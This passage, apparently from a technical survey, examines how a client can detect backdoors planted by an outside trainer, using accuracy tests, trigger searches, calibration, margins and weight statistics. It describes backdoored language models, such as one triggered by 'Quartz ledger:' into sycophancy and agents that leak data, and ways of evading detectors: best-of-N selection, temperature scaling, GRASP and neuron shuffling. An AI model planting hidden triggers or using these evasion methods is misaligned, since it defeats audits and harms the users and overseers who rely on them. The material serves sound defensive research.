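The triggers worked 93% to 100% of the time after poisoning and 96% to 100% of the time after editing. Editing lowered accuracy by at most three points, once on digits and once on house numbers. The ResNet and the face network, which are much larger, lost no accuracy. This fits the idea that spare capacity matters, but the tasks and triggers also differed, so the table can't isolate the effect of size.

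The largest drop in accuracy, from 81% to 74%, came from poisoning the small fully connected network on house numbers with a square trigger. Its backdoor was also the least reliable, at 93%. With the two other triggers, the same kind of network reached 83%, higher than the clean network's 81%. A client could easily have caught the 74% version, but a trainer who had seen that score would presumably have picked another trigger.

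With further training, a trainer can recover most or all of the three points of accuracy that editing alone might lose. Hong and colleagues trained their edited networks for five more passes over clean data. Accuracy returned to the level of the original networks, and the triggers still worked 88% to 100% of the time. They point out that a trainer can do this before delivery.

A backdoor can reduce clean accuracy much more if it must remain strong after retraining. Gu and colleagues also studied a user who downloads a network for US signs and retrains its last layers on Swedish ones. When the US network had a backdoor, the retrained network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% when the US network was clean. The trigger reduced accuracy only to 61.6%, so the backdoor had survived in weakened form. Gu and colleagues then strengthened the US network's response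 to the trigger by different amounts before the user's retraining. A moderate increase lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The strongest setting lowered triggered accuracy to 30.8% and clean accuracy to 59.4%, a drop that a user who expected about 73% on clean signs would surely have noticed.

### Telling a loss from an unlucky run

Accuracy, like the weights, varies from one training run to the next. Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in random order. Hong and colleagues add that the hardware also introduces randomness because of how it speeds up arithmetic. A client who finds a model's accuracy half a point below expectations has to ask how often an honestly trained model would score that low by chance.

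The error rates of the 90 digit networks spanned 0.22 points, which gives a rough idea of the spread on an easy task. Ninety draws from a normal distribution typically span about five standard deviations, so this range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.045 points. Some of that variation must come from the different backdoors, so chance alone probably accounts for less. If honest runs did vary by 0.045 points, a client who knew the honest runs' average score on the same test images could detect a loss of about 0.11 points with 80% power. The worst of the 90 networks lost more than that, but most probably didn't.

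The differences are larger on harder tasks. The poisoned ResNet18 in the table scored two points higher than its clean counterpart, and so did two of the three small networks that read house numbers. A backdoor is unlikely to improve a network's ordinary accuracy, so these gains probably come from chance or differences in training. Either could also leave a clean model two points below expectations.

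Let s be the standard deviation between honest runs and e the standard error of the test. If the client knows the average accuracy of honest runs, accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and wants 80% power, the smallest loss it can detect is about

2.49 × √(s² + e²)

For the bank's 10,000 applications at 94% accuracy, e is 0.24 points. The values of s below are illustrative.

| Standard deviation between honest runs | Detectable loss, 10,000 examples | Detectable loss, unlimited examples |
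| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 points | 0.64 points | 0.25 points |
| 0.2 points | 0.77 points | 0.50 points |
| 0.5 points | 1.38 points | 1.24 points |
| 1 point | 2.56 points | 2.49 points |

More test data makes a backdoor's accuracy loss much easier to detect when honest training runs have nearly identical accuracy, but hardly helps when they differ by a percentage point. With 10,000 examples, the yellow square's 0.7-point loss would be detectable only in the first row. The bomb's 2.9-point loss and the edited networks' three-point loss would be detectable in every row, unless the trainer had repaired the damage.

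In practice the client also has to estimate the average and spread of honestly trained models' accuracy. Suppose it trains the recipe five times itself and finds a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With so few runs, it would have to set the rejection threshold about 1.2 points below their average to keep false alarms at 5%. If it knew the true average and spread, 0.8 points would be enough. Few clients who outsource training can afford five runs.

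The trainer can also hide a loss of accuracy by training several backdoored models and delivering the most accurate one. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation s is 0.5 points, picking the best of ten can hide a loss of roughly 0.75 points, as long as the differences between runs reflect real accuracy and not luck on the trainer's own test data. TrojAI's test team selected its models in a similar way. Besides the 19,264 models in its datasets, Reese and colleagues list 28,235 leftover models that either missed the accuracy requirements or were surplus. This selection makes the models in the datasets look more accurate than a typical attempt at planting a backdoor, but a dishonest trainer would also discard failed attempts.

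Under the acceptance rule, the client compares the model's score with the target a*, which may be lower than the honestly trained accuracy used as the baseline so far. If a client had asked for 87% on the road signs, an honest trainer would have beaten that target by three points, and three of the four backdoored networks would have passed.

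## Widening the test set with noise, patches and guessed triggers

A client who knows that a backdoor barely changes clean accuracy will naturally try inputs that the held-out set lacks. The client can collect more examples from rare groups, add noise to ordinary inputs, paste patches onto images or add odd phrases to prompts. Many of these tests need no new labels. For example, if the bank changes only the last digits of the numbers in an application that the model refused, the model should refuse it again unless the case was borderline, so an approval is suspicious.

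### Rare groups and damaged inputs

If the bank tests 3,000 applicants over 70 instead of 200 and again sees no failures, its bound on the failure rate in that group falls from 1.5% to 0.1%. This rules out a model that generally handles older applicants badly, but the test would still probably miss a trigger that one in 100,000 of them carries.

The client may not know which groups to examine. Reese and colleagues tried an automatic search on an honestly trained network that sorts satellite images into about 60 kinds of facility. For each kind, they split the images in many ways by time of day, month, cloud cover or map zone, and compared the error rates of the two parts using

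z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p and p′ are the error rates, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p\* is the error rate of both parts together. For example, 60 errors on 200 images against 300 errors on 2,000 gives z = 5.5. For military facilities, the comparison between images taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and all the others gave a score of 14.3 in absolute value. Trying many splits inflates the largest score, but even 100,000 comparisons would rarely produce one above 5 by chance. The search only covers attributes that someone has recorded, so it would find a yellow note on a stop sign only if the records mentioned notes.

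Corruption tests add noise, blur, fog or a colour change to ordinary images. They show whether a model can cope with bad weather or a dirty lens, but they set off a backdoor only if the corruption reproduces the trigger. Suppose noise turns 5% of the pixels in a digit image white. The single bright corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger would appear in one noisy image out of 20, and the client might notice that the model read many digits as one too high. A trigger of four white and five black pixels in the same dark corner would appear with probability 0.05⁴ × 0.95⁵, or about once in 200,000 noisy images.

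Colour changes are more useful against backdoors triggered by a photo filter, such as a sepia tone over the whole image. TrojAI's test team planted some backdoors of this kind. A client who applies common photo filters to its held-out images could well trigger one, and a pass is evidence against backdoors that use the filters it tried. Networks without backdoors also lose accuracy on altered images, as the clean sign-reading network did when Gu and colleagues added yellow squares, so the client has to know how large a loss is normal.

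### Counting the possible triggers

A black-and-white patch of 3×3 pixels has 2⁹, or 512, possible patterns. On a 28×28 image, the size of the handwritten digits, it fits in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so there are 346,112 possible triggers. At 1,000 queries a second, trying each on one image takes about six minutes. One image is not enough, because a trigger may work on only one digit or fail occasionally. With ten images of each digit, the search takes 34.6 million queries and just under ten hours. A trigger that works at least half the time on some digit has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on all ten images of it.

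If this search finds nothing, the client has good evidence against every trigger on the list, even if the trainer knew about the search. But a trainer who knew would have picked a trigger that isn't on the list, and slightly more complicated triggers are much harder to search for.

| Type of trigger | Possibilities | Time at 1,000 queries a second, one query each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3×3 patch, black and white | 346,112 | 6 minutes |
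| 5×5 patch, black and white | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 224 days |
| 3×3 patch, 256 shades of grey | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 trillion years |
| One token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| Two tokens | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 29 days |
| Three tokens | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4,000 years |

The last three rows are for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a thousand times the hardware, the client could try every three-token phrase in four years, but the check would no longer be inexpensive.

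Even a correctly guessed trigger may have no visible effect in some prompts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that agrees with whatever answer the user suggests if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". A tester who put this phrase before a question without a suggested answer would probably see nothing unusual.

A trigger can also have two parts. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes an attack on robot controllers that worked 75% to 81% of the time when an image pattern and a text trigger appeared together, but at most 4% of the time with the image pattern alone. Trying every pairing of a 3×3 patch with a single token would take 200 days.

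Whether the bank can find the trigger depends on how the company built it. If only the last three digits of the amount matter, the bank can resubmit each refused application with all 1,000 endings. If the trigger is the 20-group checksum, the bank can scramble the low-order digits throughout a refused application. About one scrambled copy in a million will satisfy the checksum, so finding one should take 17 minutes of queries on average. This is much easier than collecting 3.1 million real applications. With 2,048 groups the same search is infeasible, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors cannot be found with any feasible number of queries.

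### Triggers that also fire on near misses

The times in the table assume that only the exact trigger works. If K out of N candidates set off the backdoor, a random search takes about N/K guesses on average. Suppose a three-token trigger also fires when any two of its tokens are correct and in the right place. Then K is about 150,000, and the average search takes under ten days instead of thousands of years.

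Partial or approximate versions of a trigger do activate some backdoors. The Hacker News (2026) reports this as one of the findings behind a scanner that Microsoft announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a model that controlled a small vehicle had learned "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully" as triggers. These worked more than 90% of the time, and the unseen words "tardily" and "slower" worked more than 75% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that substitute trigger words produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

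Other backdoors respond to a much narrower range of triggers. One of the robot controllers in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* had learned the text trigger "[DISRUPT]", which worked 67% of the time when a second trigger, in the robot's state, was also present. The lower-case version worked equally well, and the unrelated "[KEY]" and "[STOP]" worked 48% and 32% of the time. But the plain word "disrupt" never worked, and putting the trigger at the start of the instruction reduced its success rate to 20%. A tester might find this backdoor by trying bracketed words but would not find it by trying threatening sentences.

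Partial matches could let a tester find a trigger phrase one word at a time. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) tested the trigger "tell me seriously" on a sentiment classifier. The full phrase worked 99% of the time and "seriously" alone worked 21% of the time, though some of the 21% may be ordinary errors. Trying 50,000 words on 100 prompts each takes 83 minutes, and a word that changed 21 answers out of 100 might stand out. The study presents this method as less promising than that suggests, because the success rate falls so far when words are missing. It notes that partial triggers work better on image networks.

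A trainer can also teach the model not to react to near matches of the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe an attack whose trigger is one phrase in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and another in the user's message. The trainer adds examples that teach the model to behave normally unless both phrases are present.

Ordinary prompts sometimes set off a backdoor by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies language models that use outside tools and leak private data when a request contains certain words. Out of 5,000 general queries, about 1% set off a one-word trigger, 0.2% to 0.3% a two-word trigger and 0.1% a five-word trigger. At the 0.1% rate, a client who ran 3,000 ordinary queries and logged every tool use would have a 95% chance of recording at least one leak.

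A language model's output may even reveal its trigger. Some early TrojAI models had been trained on "mercury laboratory thermometer" so often in the doctored data that they completed the phrase whenever a prompt contained "mercury". A client could look for such completions by trying each token in the vocabulary. The test team found these backdoors too easy to detect and changed its method. Letting a model write freely may reveal much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 random outputs was related to the planted backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

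### Honest networks that fail on patches

Honestly trained networks have weaknesses that look like backdoors. TrojAI calls these weaknesses natural Trojans, or natural vulnerabilities. For example, a network trained on aerial photographs may learn to associate sports fields with schools. An army could then disguise a base as a school by building a football pitch on it, even though nobody had tampered with the network.

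The TrojAI team counted the clean models that at least half of the contest's best detectors misclassified as backdoored. In most of the twelve rounds it examined, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, the misclassified models had typically received stronger adversarial training, which trains a network to resist deliberately altered inputs. But many models with similar training were not misclassified this way, so the team could not say that the training was the cause.

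The team also used optimisation to design patches to fool its road-sign classifiers. Large patches usually fooled clean and backdoored models alike, because a big enough patch in the background acts as the main sign. The most informative patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, as the planted triggers did. On backdoored models, some of these worked more than 80% of the time, and many were rediscovered triggers. When the images came from a class with a planted trigger, 73% of these strong patches produced the planted answer.

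After the team excluded patches that overlapped with planted triggers, clean and backdoored models gave similar results. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Nearly all small patches of random noise worked less than 10% of the time. Pasting random patches onto images is therefore a weak test, since it finds few natural flaws and has little chance of hitting a planted trigger.

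Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the contest's scores in that round. But a client can't treat 80% as a general dividing line. In object detection, where a network finds and labels several objects in one picture, optimised patches could fool clean models more than half the time, while reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time.

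Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found the same difficulty with Neural Cleanse, a well-known method of searching for triggers. It could produce a working trigger for any class, including classes without a backdoor. One trigger for small photographs looked like an aeroplane, and the network classified it as "airplane".

TrojAI has much less evidence about language models. Its chapter on natural Trojans examines models with planted triggers and leaves natural ones to later work. In a test with five prompts for each of two triggers, backdoored models paid more attention to their own trigger word than a clean model did. The test does not show how often honestly trained language models have similar weaknesses, and a client could make the comparison only if it already knew the trigger word.

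### Searching by optimisation

Neural Cleanse is an example of trigger inversion, which uses the model's weights to work backwards from an answer to an input change that forces it. The search starts with a random patch on some clean images. It calculates how to adjust each pixel to make the chosen answer more likely, changes the patch slightly and repeats. Neural Cleanse does this for every class and flags the model if a very small change forces one of the answers. Because there is nothing halfway between two words, some methods for text search over weighted mixtures of the whole vocabulary and gradually narrow each mixture to one word.

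These searches take longer than the other tests in this section. In one object-detection round, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while the contest allowed ten minutes. A specialised method reduced this to a few hundred seconds.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, with acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. One team's detectors had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96 in eleven rounds of image and text models. Another team's ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 in eight of the same rounds, so performance depends heavily on the implementation.

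For large language models, the winning method searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tried each token as the first word of a response and checked whether the model continued with unusual certainty across many ordinary prompts. This needs tens of thousands of starting points instead of trillions of phrases. It reached an average AUC of 0.98 in tests on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. The method relies on the response being fixed text, so a backdoor that produces advertisements with varied wording should be harder to find.

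Trigger inversion generally assumes a small trigger that looks the same each time. Reese and colleagues say that it works poorly when several triggers produce the same answer or when triggers resemble ordinary data. Weak backdoors can also be hard to detect. In one language-model round, four detectors of various kinds had perfect AUCs, but on twelve models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. In the question-answering round, the median loss of AUC on weaker backdoors was under 0.05.

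Lukas and Kerschbaum tried to separate planted triggers from natural weaknesses. They repaired a copy of the model with a small set of trusted images, then searched for a patch that fooled the original but not the repaired copy. Natural weaknesses should mostly affect both, so a patch that fools only the original is more likely to be a planted trigger. The method worked well against attackers who could only poison the training data. Attackers who also controlled the weights, as the client's trainer does, could make backdoors that were harder to detect and remove.

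A trainer can also make a backdoor harder for a trigger search to find. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a training method that alters how quickly a model's answers change around triggered inputs. Backdoors trained this way still worked, but searches that relied on those changes failed to detect them.

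## Checking calibration, confidence and margins

A classifier normally gives a confidence with each answer. The bank's model might approve one application with 98% confidence and another with 60%, but the accuracy test counts both the same way. Checking the confidences requires no new data, and some detectors examine them for traces of a backdoor.

### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. To measure how far a model departs from this, the client sorts its answers into bins by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

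expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose the bank sorts 10,000 answers into two bins. The 8,000 answers in the first have an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.97. For the other 2,000, the figures are 0.80 and 0.75. The error is then

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018

Testers usually use more than two bins, such as the fifteen in *Calibration Attacks* (2024). With the two bins here, a perfectly calibrated model would still score about 0.002 by chance, so a score of 0.018 means the model really is a little overconfident.

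The calibration error reveals little about a backdoor, because the bank calculates it from the same ordinary applications as the accuracy. A backdoor that changes the model's outputs only on triggered inputs can change the calibration error by at most 2 × P(T). This limit is twice the one for accuracy because an altered answer can affect both the bin it leaves and the bin it joins. For the 20-group checksum, the limit is about 0.000002.

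The trainer can also adjust calibration directly. A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the scores z into confidences:

confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ / c) / sum over all classes j of exp(zⱼ / c)

The constant c is normally 1. If "approve" scores 4 and "refuse" scores 0, the model approves with 98% confidence. Dividing the scores by c = 2 lowers the confidence to 88%, and c = 3 lowers it to 79%. The model still approves each time because "approve" still has the higher score. Choosing c to make confidence match accuracy on spare labelled examples is called temperature scaling, and *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the standard ways to calibrate a model. A dishonest trainer can do the same after planting a backdoor. Dividing the last layer's weights by c has the same effect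 as dividing the scores, and it doesn't change the architecture the client ordered. The trigger works as well as before, since the predicted class doesn't change on triggered inputs either.

Honest models can be badly calibrated too. Some honest training recipes use label smoothing, which discourages a network from becoming too confident, and others don't. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows how much confidence can vary between text classifiers without a backdoor. The ordinary version had an average confidence of 97% on clean inputs. A version with lowered confidence averaged just over 50% but was still right about 89% of the time, so its calibration error was 39 points.

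No published study seems to have compared the calibration error of backdoored and honest models, so the case against this check rests on reasoning rather than measurement. The nearest evidence is in *Confidence Matters* (2022), for which Wang, Yao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on data with different shares of altered images. Accuracy on clean inputs and average confidence on clean training images both stayed fairly stable as the share rose. But the two figures come from different images, and together they don't give a calibration error.

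### Backdoors that change only the confidence

Many systems send uncertain cases to a person, so a trainer can do harm by changing a model's confidence without changing its answers. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that does this in four language models by fine-tuning them on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. On questions with the trigger, they trained each model to spread its probability almost evenly over the options while keeping its original answer slightly ahead. One trigger replaced "Answer:" with "The answer is".

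Zeng and colleagues measured uncertainty partly by entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and about 1.79 when six options share it equally. Inserting a short text as the trigger raised uncertainty on every test question for three of the four models and on 97.2% of questions for the fourth. Any rise counted as a success, so these rates don't show how much uncertainty rose. Accuracy on clean questions stayed very close to that of the original models.

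The experiment measured accuracy and uncertainty but not calibration error on clean questions. Training may have changed calibration as a side effect, because Zeng and colleagues used the model's own answers as the correct labels on those questions, which rewards higher confidence. A client with a good baseline might notice such a shift, but the trainer could correct much of it by temperature scaling.

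Rabanser and colleagues consider a lender that wants to turn away a group of applicants without openly refusing them. It lowers the model's confidence for that group, so that the applicants end up in a lengthy review. In the training method for this, called Mirage, the model learns normally from everyone else. For the chosen group, it learns to give the correct answer a probability of

ε + (1 − ε)/C

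where C is the number of classes and ε sets how far the correct answer stays ahead. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the model should be only 60% confident in the right answer.

Calibration error can expose this. If the model is right about 95% of the group but only 60% confident, the gap is 35 points. If the group makes up 2% of applications, the gap adds at most 0.007 to the overall error, but a bank that calculates the error for the group separately will see the full gap. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the auditor's data must cover the affected group. They also prove that someone can alter a network to change its scores by a chosen amount within a given range of inputs without changing them anywhere else. Their construction adds neurons, so a trainer who must use the client's architecture would need spare neurons in it.

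An unusual confidence score, like a wrong answer, does not prove that a model has a backdoor. *Calibration Attacks* and *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) both describe small changes to an input that shift a model's confidence without changing its answer.

### The widest margin for each class

Some detectors examine scores on artificial inputs, where a backdoor may have a larger effect than it does on the client's data. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) looks for a class that the network can be made to choose by an unusually wide margin. The margin of a class is its raw score minus the highest score of any other class. For each class, the method starts from 30 images of random pixels, repeatedly adjusts the pixels of each to widen the margin, and keeps the largest margin it finds. Unlike trigger inversion, it needs no real images and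 no guess about the form of the trigger.

The method assumes that a network overfits to the trigger. Photographs of birds vary widely, but the trigger looks much the same in every altered training image. The network therefore learns to raise the planted class's score and lower the others whenever the trigger appears.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that gets every training image right by a margin of at least τ. On an ordinary image of a cat, the "cat" score is at least τ above the "bird" score. If the trainer adds a trigger and labels the image "bird", the "bird" score must be at least τ above the "cat" score. So the trigger alone has shifted the difference by at least 2τ. Deep networks aren't linear, so for them the assumption rests on experiments.

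To decide whether the widest margin is suspicious, the method fits a probability distribution to the margins of the other classes. Let q be the share of that distribution below the widest margin. With K classes, the p-value is

1 − q^(K−1)

and the method flags the model if this is below 0.05. With ten classes, q = 0.99 gives 0.086, which passes, while q = 0.999 gives 0.009, which doesn't. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't help the trainer here because it shrinks every margin in the same proportion.

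Checking a CIFAR-10 classifier took 27 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 35 minutes to train the classifier. The results below cover five kinds of trigger, and a detection counts only if the method also identifies the right class.

| p-value threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 11.3% |
| 0.02 | 88.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.01 | 85.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.005 | 82.3% | 0% |

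At the first threshold, the false-alarm rate was more than twice the intended 5%. Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to having only nine other margins from which to estimate the distribution. The zero in the last row comes from only 30 clean models for this dataset, so by the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method raised no false alarms on the 30 clean models and found 90% to 100% of the backdoors in three groups of attacked models.

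The bank could not use this test as it stands, because a model that only approves or refuses has two classes, which leaves a single margin to represent normal behaviour. The method may also work poorly on data made of categories instead of continuous numbers, because it searches by making small adjustments to the input. And it cannot pick out an unusual class if every class is a target, as in the digit reader that answers with the next digit up. For such backdoors, Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest a fixed threshold based on knowledge of the task. In their test, this threshold almost completely separated the margins of backdoored and clean classes, but the test used ten clean classifiers for comparison.

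Honest training can also produce an unusually wide margin. The method tolerated a moderate class imbalance but wrongly flagged clean models when one class had far more training images than the others. Among models that classified three-dimensional shapes, it flagged two of ten clean ones and missed three of ten backdoored ones. Clean models of this type often have a pattern that forces one answer on many inputs, much like the natural Trojans that Reese and colleagues describe.

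A trainer who optimises a model against an output-based detector can often erase the signal the detector relies on. Wang, Xiang and colleagues did this to their own method by training a backdoored model to narrow the margin of the backdoor's target class and widen the margins of the other classes. The backdoor still worked 96% of the time, and the detector's p-value rose to 0.34. Clean accuracy was 88.75%, compared with about 91% for their ordinary backdoored models, and one training pass through the data took nearly eleven hours.

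### Confidence on the training images

DTInspector, the detector in *Confidence Matters*, also relies on the network learning the trigger very thoroughly, but it looks for the effect in the training data. When a CIFAR-10 backdoor worked 85% of the time, the network's average confidence was 0.95 on altered training images and 0.92 on clean ones. The images that the network most confidently assigns to the planted class should therefore include many with the trigger.

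Directly comparing the images a network classifies most and least confidently is unreliable, and the version that Wang, Yao and colleagues tried flagged a clean CIFAR-10 model. DTInspector instead takes the 50 most confidently and 50 least confidently classified images for each class. It creates a small patch that changes the network's prediction on most of the high-confidence images, then applies the same patch to the low-confidence images and counts how many predictions change.

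In a clean class, a patch that changes the confident answers should also change most of the less confident ones. In a planted class, the easiest way to change the confident answers is to cover the trigger. That patch does little to images that have no trigger, so it changes far fewer of the less confident answers. DTInspector flags the model if the share of less confident answers that change is an outlier for one class.

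It found the backdoor and the planted class in 16 of 17 combinations of attack and dataset. The exception was a reflection added to photographs of faces, which lay over the middle of the face, where a patch can easily change the model's answer for any photograph. The clean models for the four datasets all passed, but four models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Even a detector that wrongly flags half of all clean models would pass all four about 6% of the time.

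DTInspector also works only if the backdoor is fairly strong. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested it while altering fewer and fewer of the 50,000 training images. It worked down to 0.07% (35 images), where the trigger succeeded 72% of the time, but failed at 0.06%, where the trigger still succeeded 66% of the time. They consider this a less effective attack, but many rejected loan applicants would pay for a 66% chance of approval.

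For a client, the larger problem is access to the data. DTInspector needs the images the trainer used to train the network, including the altered ones. The client has only the originals it sent, and a dishonest trainer has no reason to hand over the altered images. A trainer who edits the weights directly may not have any. Wang, Yao and colleagues designed the method for people who collect data from the web and train the network themselves, and they exclude attackers who control the training.

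### The distance to a different answer

Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020), in *Odyssey*, consider outsourced training, and they use "margin" in another sense, as the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the model's answer, averaged over many inputs. For a linear classifier with two classes, weights w and constant b, an input x has a margin of

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. In a deep network, the boundary between two answers is curved. The method treats it as flat near the input, moves the input to the flat boundary and repeats until the answer changes.

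A planted shortcut to another class might bring the decision boundary with that class closer to ordinary images. To test this, Edraki and colleagues trained 3,460 models, about half of them clean, on three image datasets. Some backdoors sent every triggered image to one class, and others chose the target class based on the image's original class.

| Dataset | Margin, clean | Margin, one planted class | Margin, different planted answers | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
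| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 92–96% | 20% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 71–82% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 96–99% | 0.5% |

Backdoors with one planted class reduced the average margin on all three datasets. Backdoors with different planted answers increased it on clothing and CIFAR-10, perhaps because the altered images made the boundary smoother. A client who rejected models with small margins would miss some backdoors. The differences on CIFAR-10 are only 3% to 6%, and a client who doesn't know how much margins vary among clean models can't tell whether that is unusual.

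The detection rates in the table come from a test that also uses the direction of the changes. The smallest changes that alter the answers for different images point in more similar directions in a backdoored model than in a clean one. The detector combines the directions for 40 images per class into a single change of fixed size and applies it to the remaining validation images. The detector flags any model that gets more than half of these images wrong.

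This worked very well on CIFAR-10, but with similar settings it would have rejected one in five clean digit classifiers. Edraki and colleagues classified 85%, 83% and 73% of models correctly on the first three TrojAI sets, but 61% on a fourth, in which both clean and backdoored models had undergone adversarial training. They had just five images per class for the models in that fourth set, too few to find the common direction reliably, and they think adversarial training also changes the shape of the boundary. A client with a large held-out set would have enough images but could not remove any effect of adversarial training, which an honest trainer may well use.

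## Checking weight statistics

A client who has the weights can examine them without running the model. A trainer who plants a backdoor has to change some of the weights, and the change may leave a few unusually large values or a layer that responds unusually strongly to one pattern. Nobody knows in advance what such a trace looks like, so the usual method is to calculate summary statistics for the weights of many models, some clean and some backdoored, and train a classifier on those statistics to tell the two groups apart. Reese and colleagues call this weight analysis, and it was one of the two main approaches to detection in TrojAI, alongside trigger inversion.

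### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI ran in rounds, each on one kind of task, such as image classification or malware detection. For a typical round, the test team produced several hundred models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided them into training, test and holdout sets. It published the training set with the backdoored models labeled, and kept the other two sets on its own machines. The competing teams used the training set to build detectors and submitted them as software packages, which the test team ran on the hidden models with no network connection. A team could submit about twice a day, so it might have slowly tuned a detector to the test set by trial and error. The test team could use the holdout set to check for this.

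The training sets shrank as the programme went on. The image rounds of 2020 each had at least 1,000 labelled models, while the first language-model round, in 2024, had 12. Reese and colleagues say this was deliberate, because a detector in real use may have very few examples to learn from.

### Turning weights into features

One team's procedure starts by calculating a set of figures, called features, for each layer of a model. The main ones are these:

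| Feature | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | The average weight |
| Variance | The average squared distance of the weights from their mean |
| Kurtosis | How far a few extreme weights dominate the spread |
| Frobenius norm | The overall size of the weights: the square root of the sum of their squares |
| Singular values | How strongly the layer stretches its input in each of several perpendicular directions |
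| Stable rank | Roughly how many of those directions matter |

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. In a layer with 1,000 weights, half of them 1 and half −1, the variance and kurtosis are both 1. If a trainer makes ten of the weights ten times as large, five positive and five negative, the variance roughly doubles, but the kurtosis rises to 25.5.

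A layer's stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A layer with 100 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 100. If one of them rises to 10, the stable rank falls to about 2, because a single direction now dominates. A strong planted reaction to one pattern could have this effect, but so could honest training on a task that depends heavily on one pattern.

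The team could also calculate the features separately for each channel, a smaller group of weights within a layer, to pick up local changes that a whole-layer average would hide. To compute singular values for a convolutional layer, the team must first flatten its four-dimensional block of weights into a matrix. Different ways of flattening give different singular values, so anyone who reuses a detector has to flatten the weights the way its builders did.

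The second step uses the features of all the labelled models to train a classifier, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The classifier then estimates the probability that each new model has a backdoor.

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the average norm of a model's weights could reveal a backdoor without a trained classifier. A backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger, so it would be expected to have larger weights. But among the ResNet image classifiers in one TrojAI round, the average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than guessing. A random forest that received each layer's norm separately classified 64% of models correctly. The norms therefore contain some information about backdoors, but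 only as a pattern across layers, for which Huster and colleagues had no good explanation. A client could not have found this pattern without labelled examples.

### Why neuron order must not matter

Huster and colleagues also developed a method that uses individual weights as features. It picks the 25 layers that best separate clean from backdoored models. From these it picks the 1,000 weights that individually separate them best, with AUCs furthest from 0.5 in either direction. A logistic regression then multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

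This can fail badly because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Consider a tiny network that calculates

3 × r(2x) + 5 × r(−x)

where r replaces negative numbers with zero. Its two neurons have incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 3 and 5. Listing the neurons the other way round gives incoming weights −1 and 2 and outgoing weights 5 and 3. The file looks different, but the network gives the same answer to every input. Ten neurons can appear in 3.6 million orders, and training from random weights is as likely to produce one as another. A detector that has learned to distrust a large seventh weight would be looking at a different neuron in every model. A dishonest trainer could also shuffle the neurons on purpose.

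Reordering a layer's weights doesn't change their mean, variance, kurtosis or norms, and swapping rows or columns of the table doesn't change its singular values. For individual weights, Huster and colleagues sort each layer from smallest to largest, so the first entry is always the smallest weight and the middle one is the median, whichever neurons they belong to. The sorted list keeps every value but doesn't record which neurons each weight connects.

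The two versions were compared on models from a separate 2022 contest, which all started from random weights, and on models from one TrojAI round, which all started from public, pre-trained networks.

| Network and task | Starting weights | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
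| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
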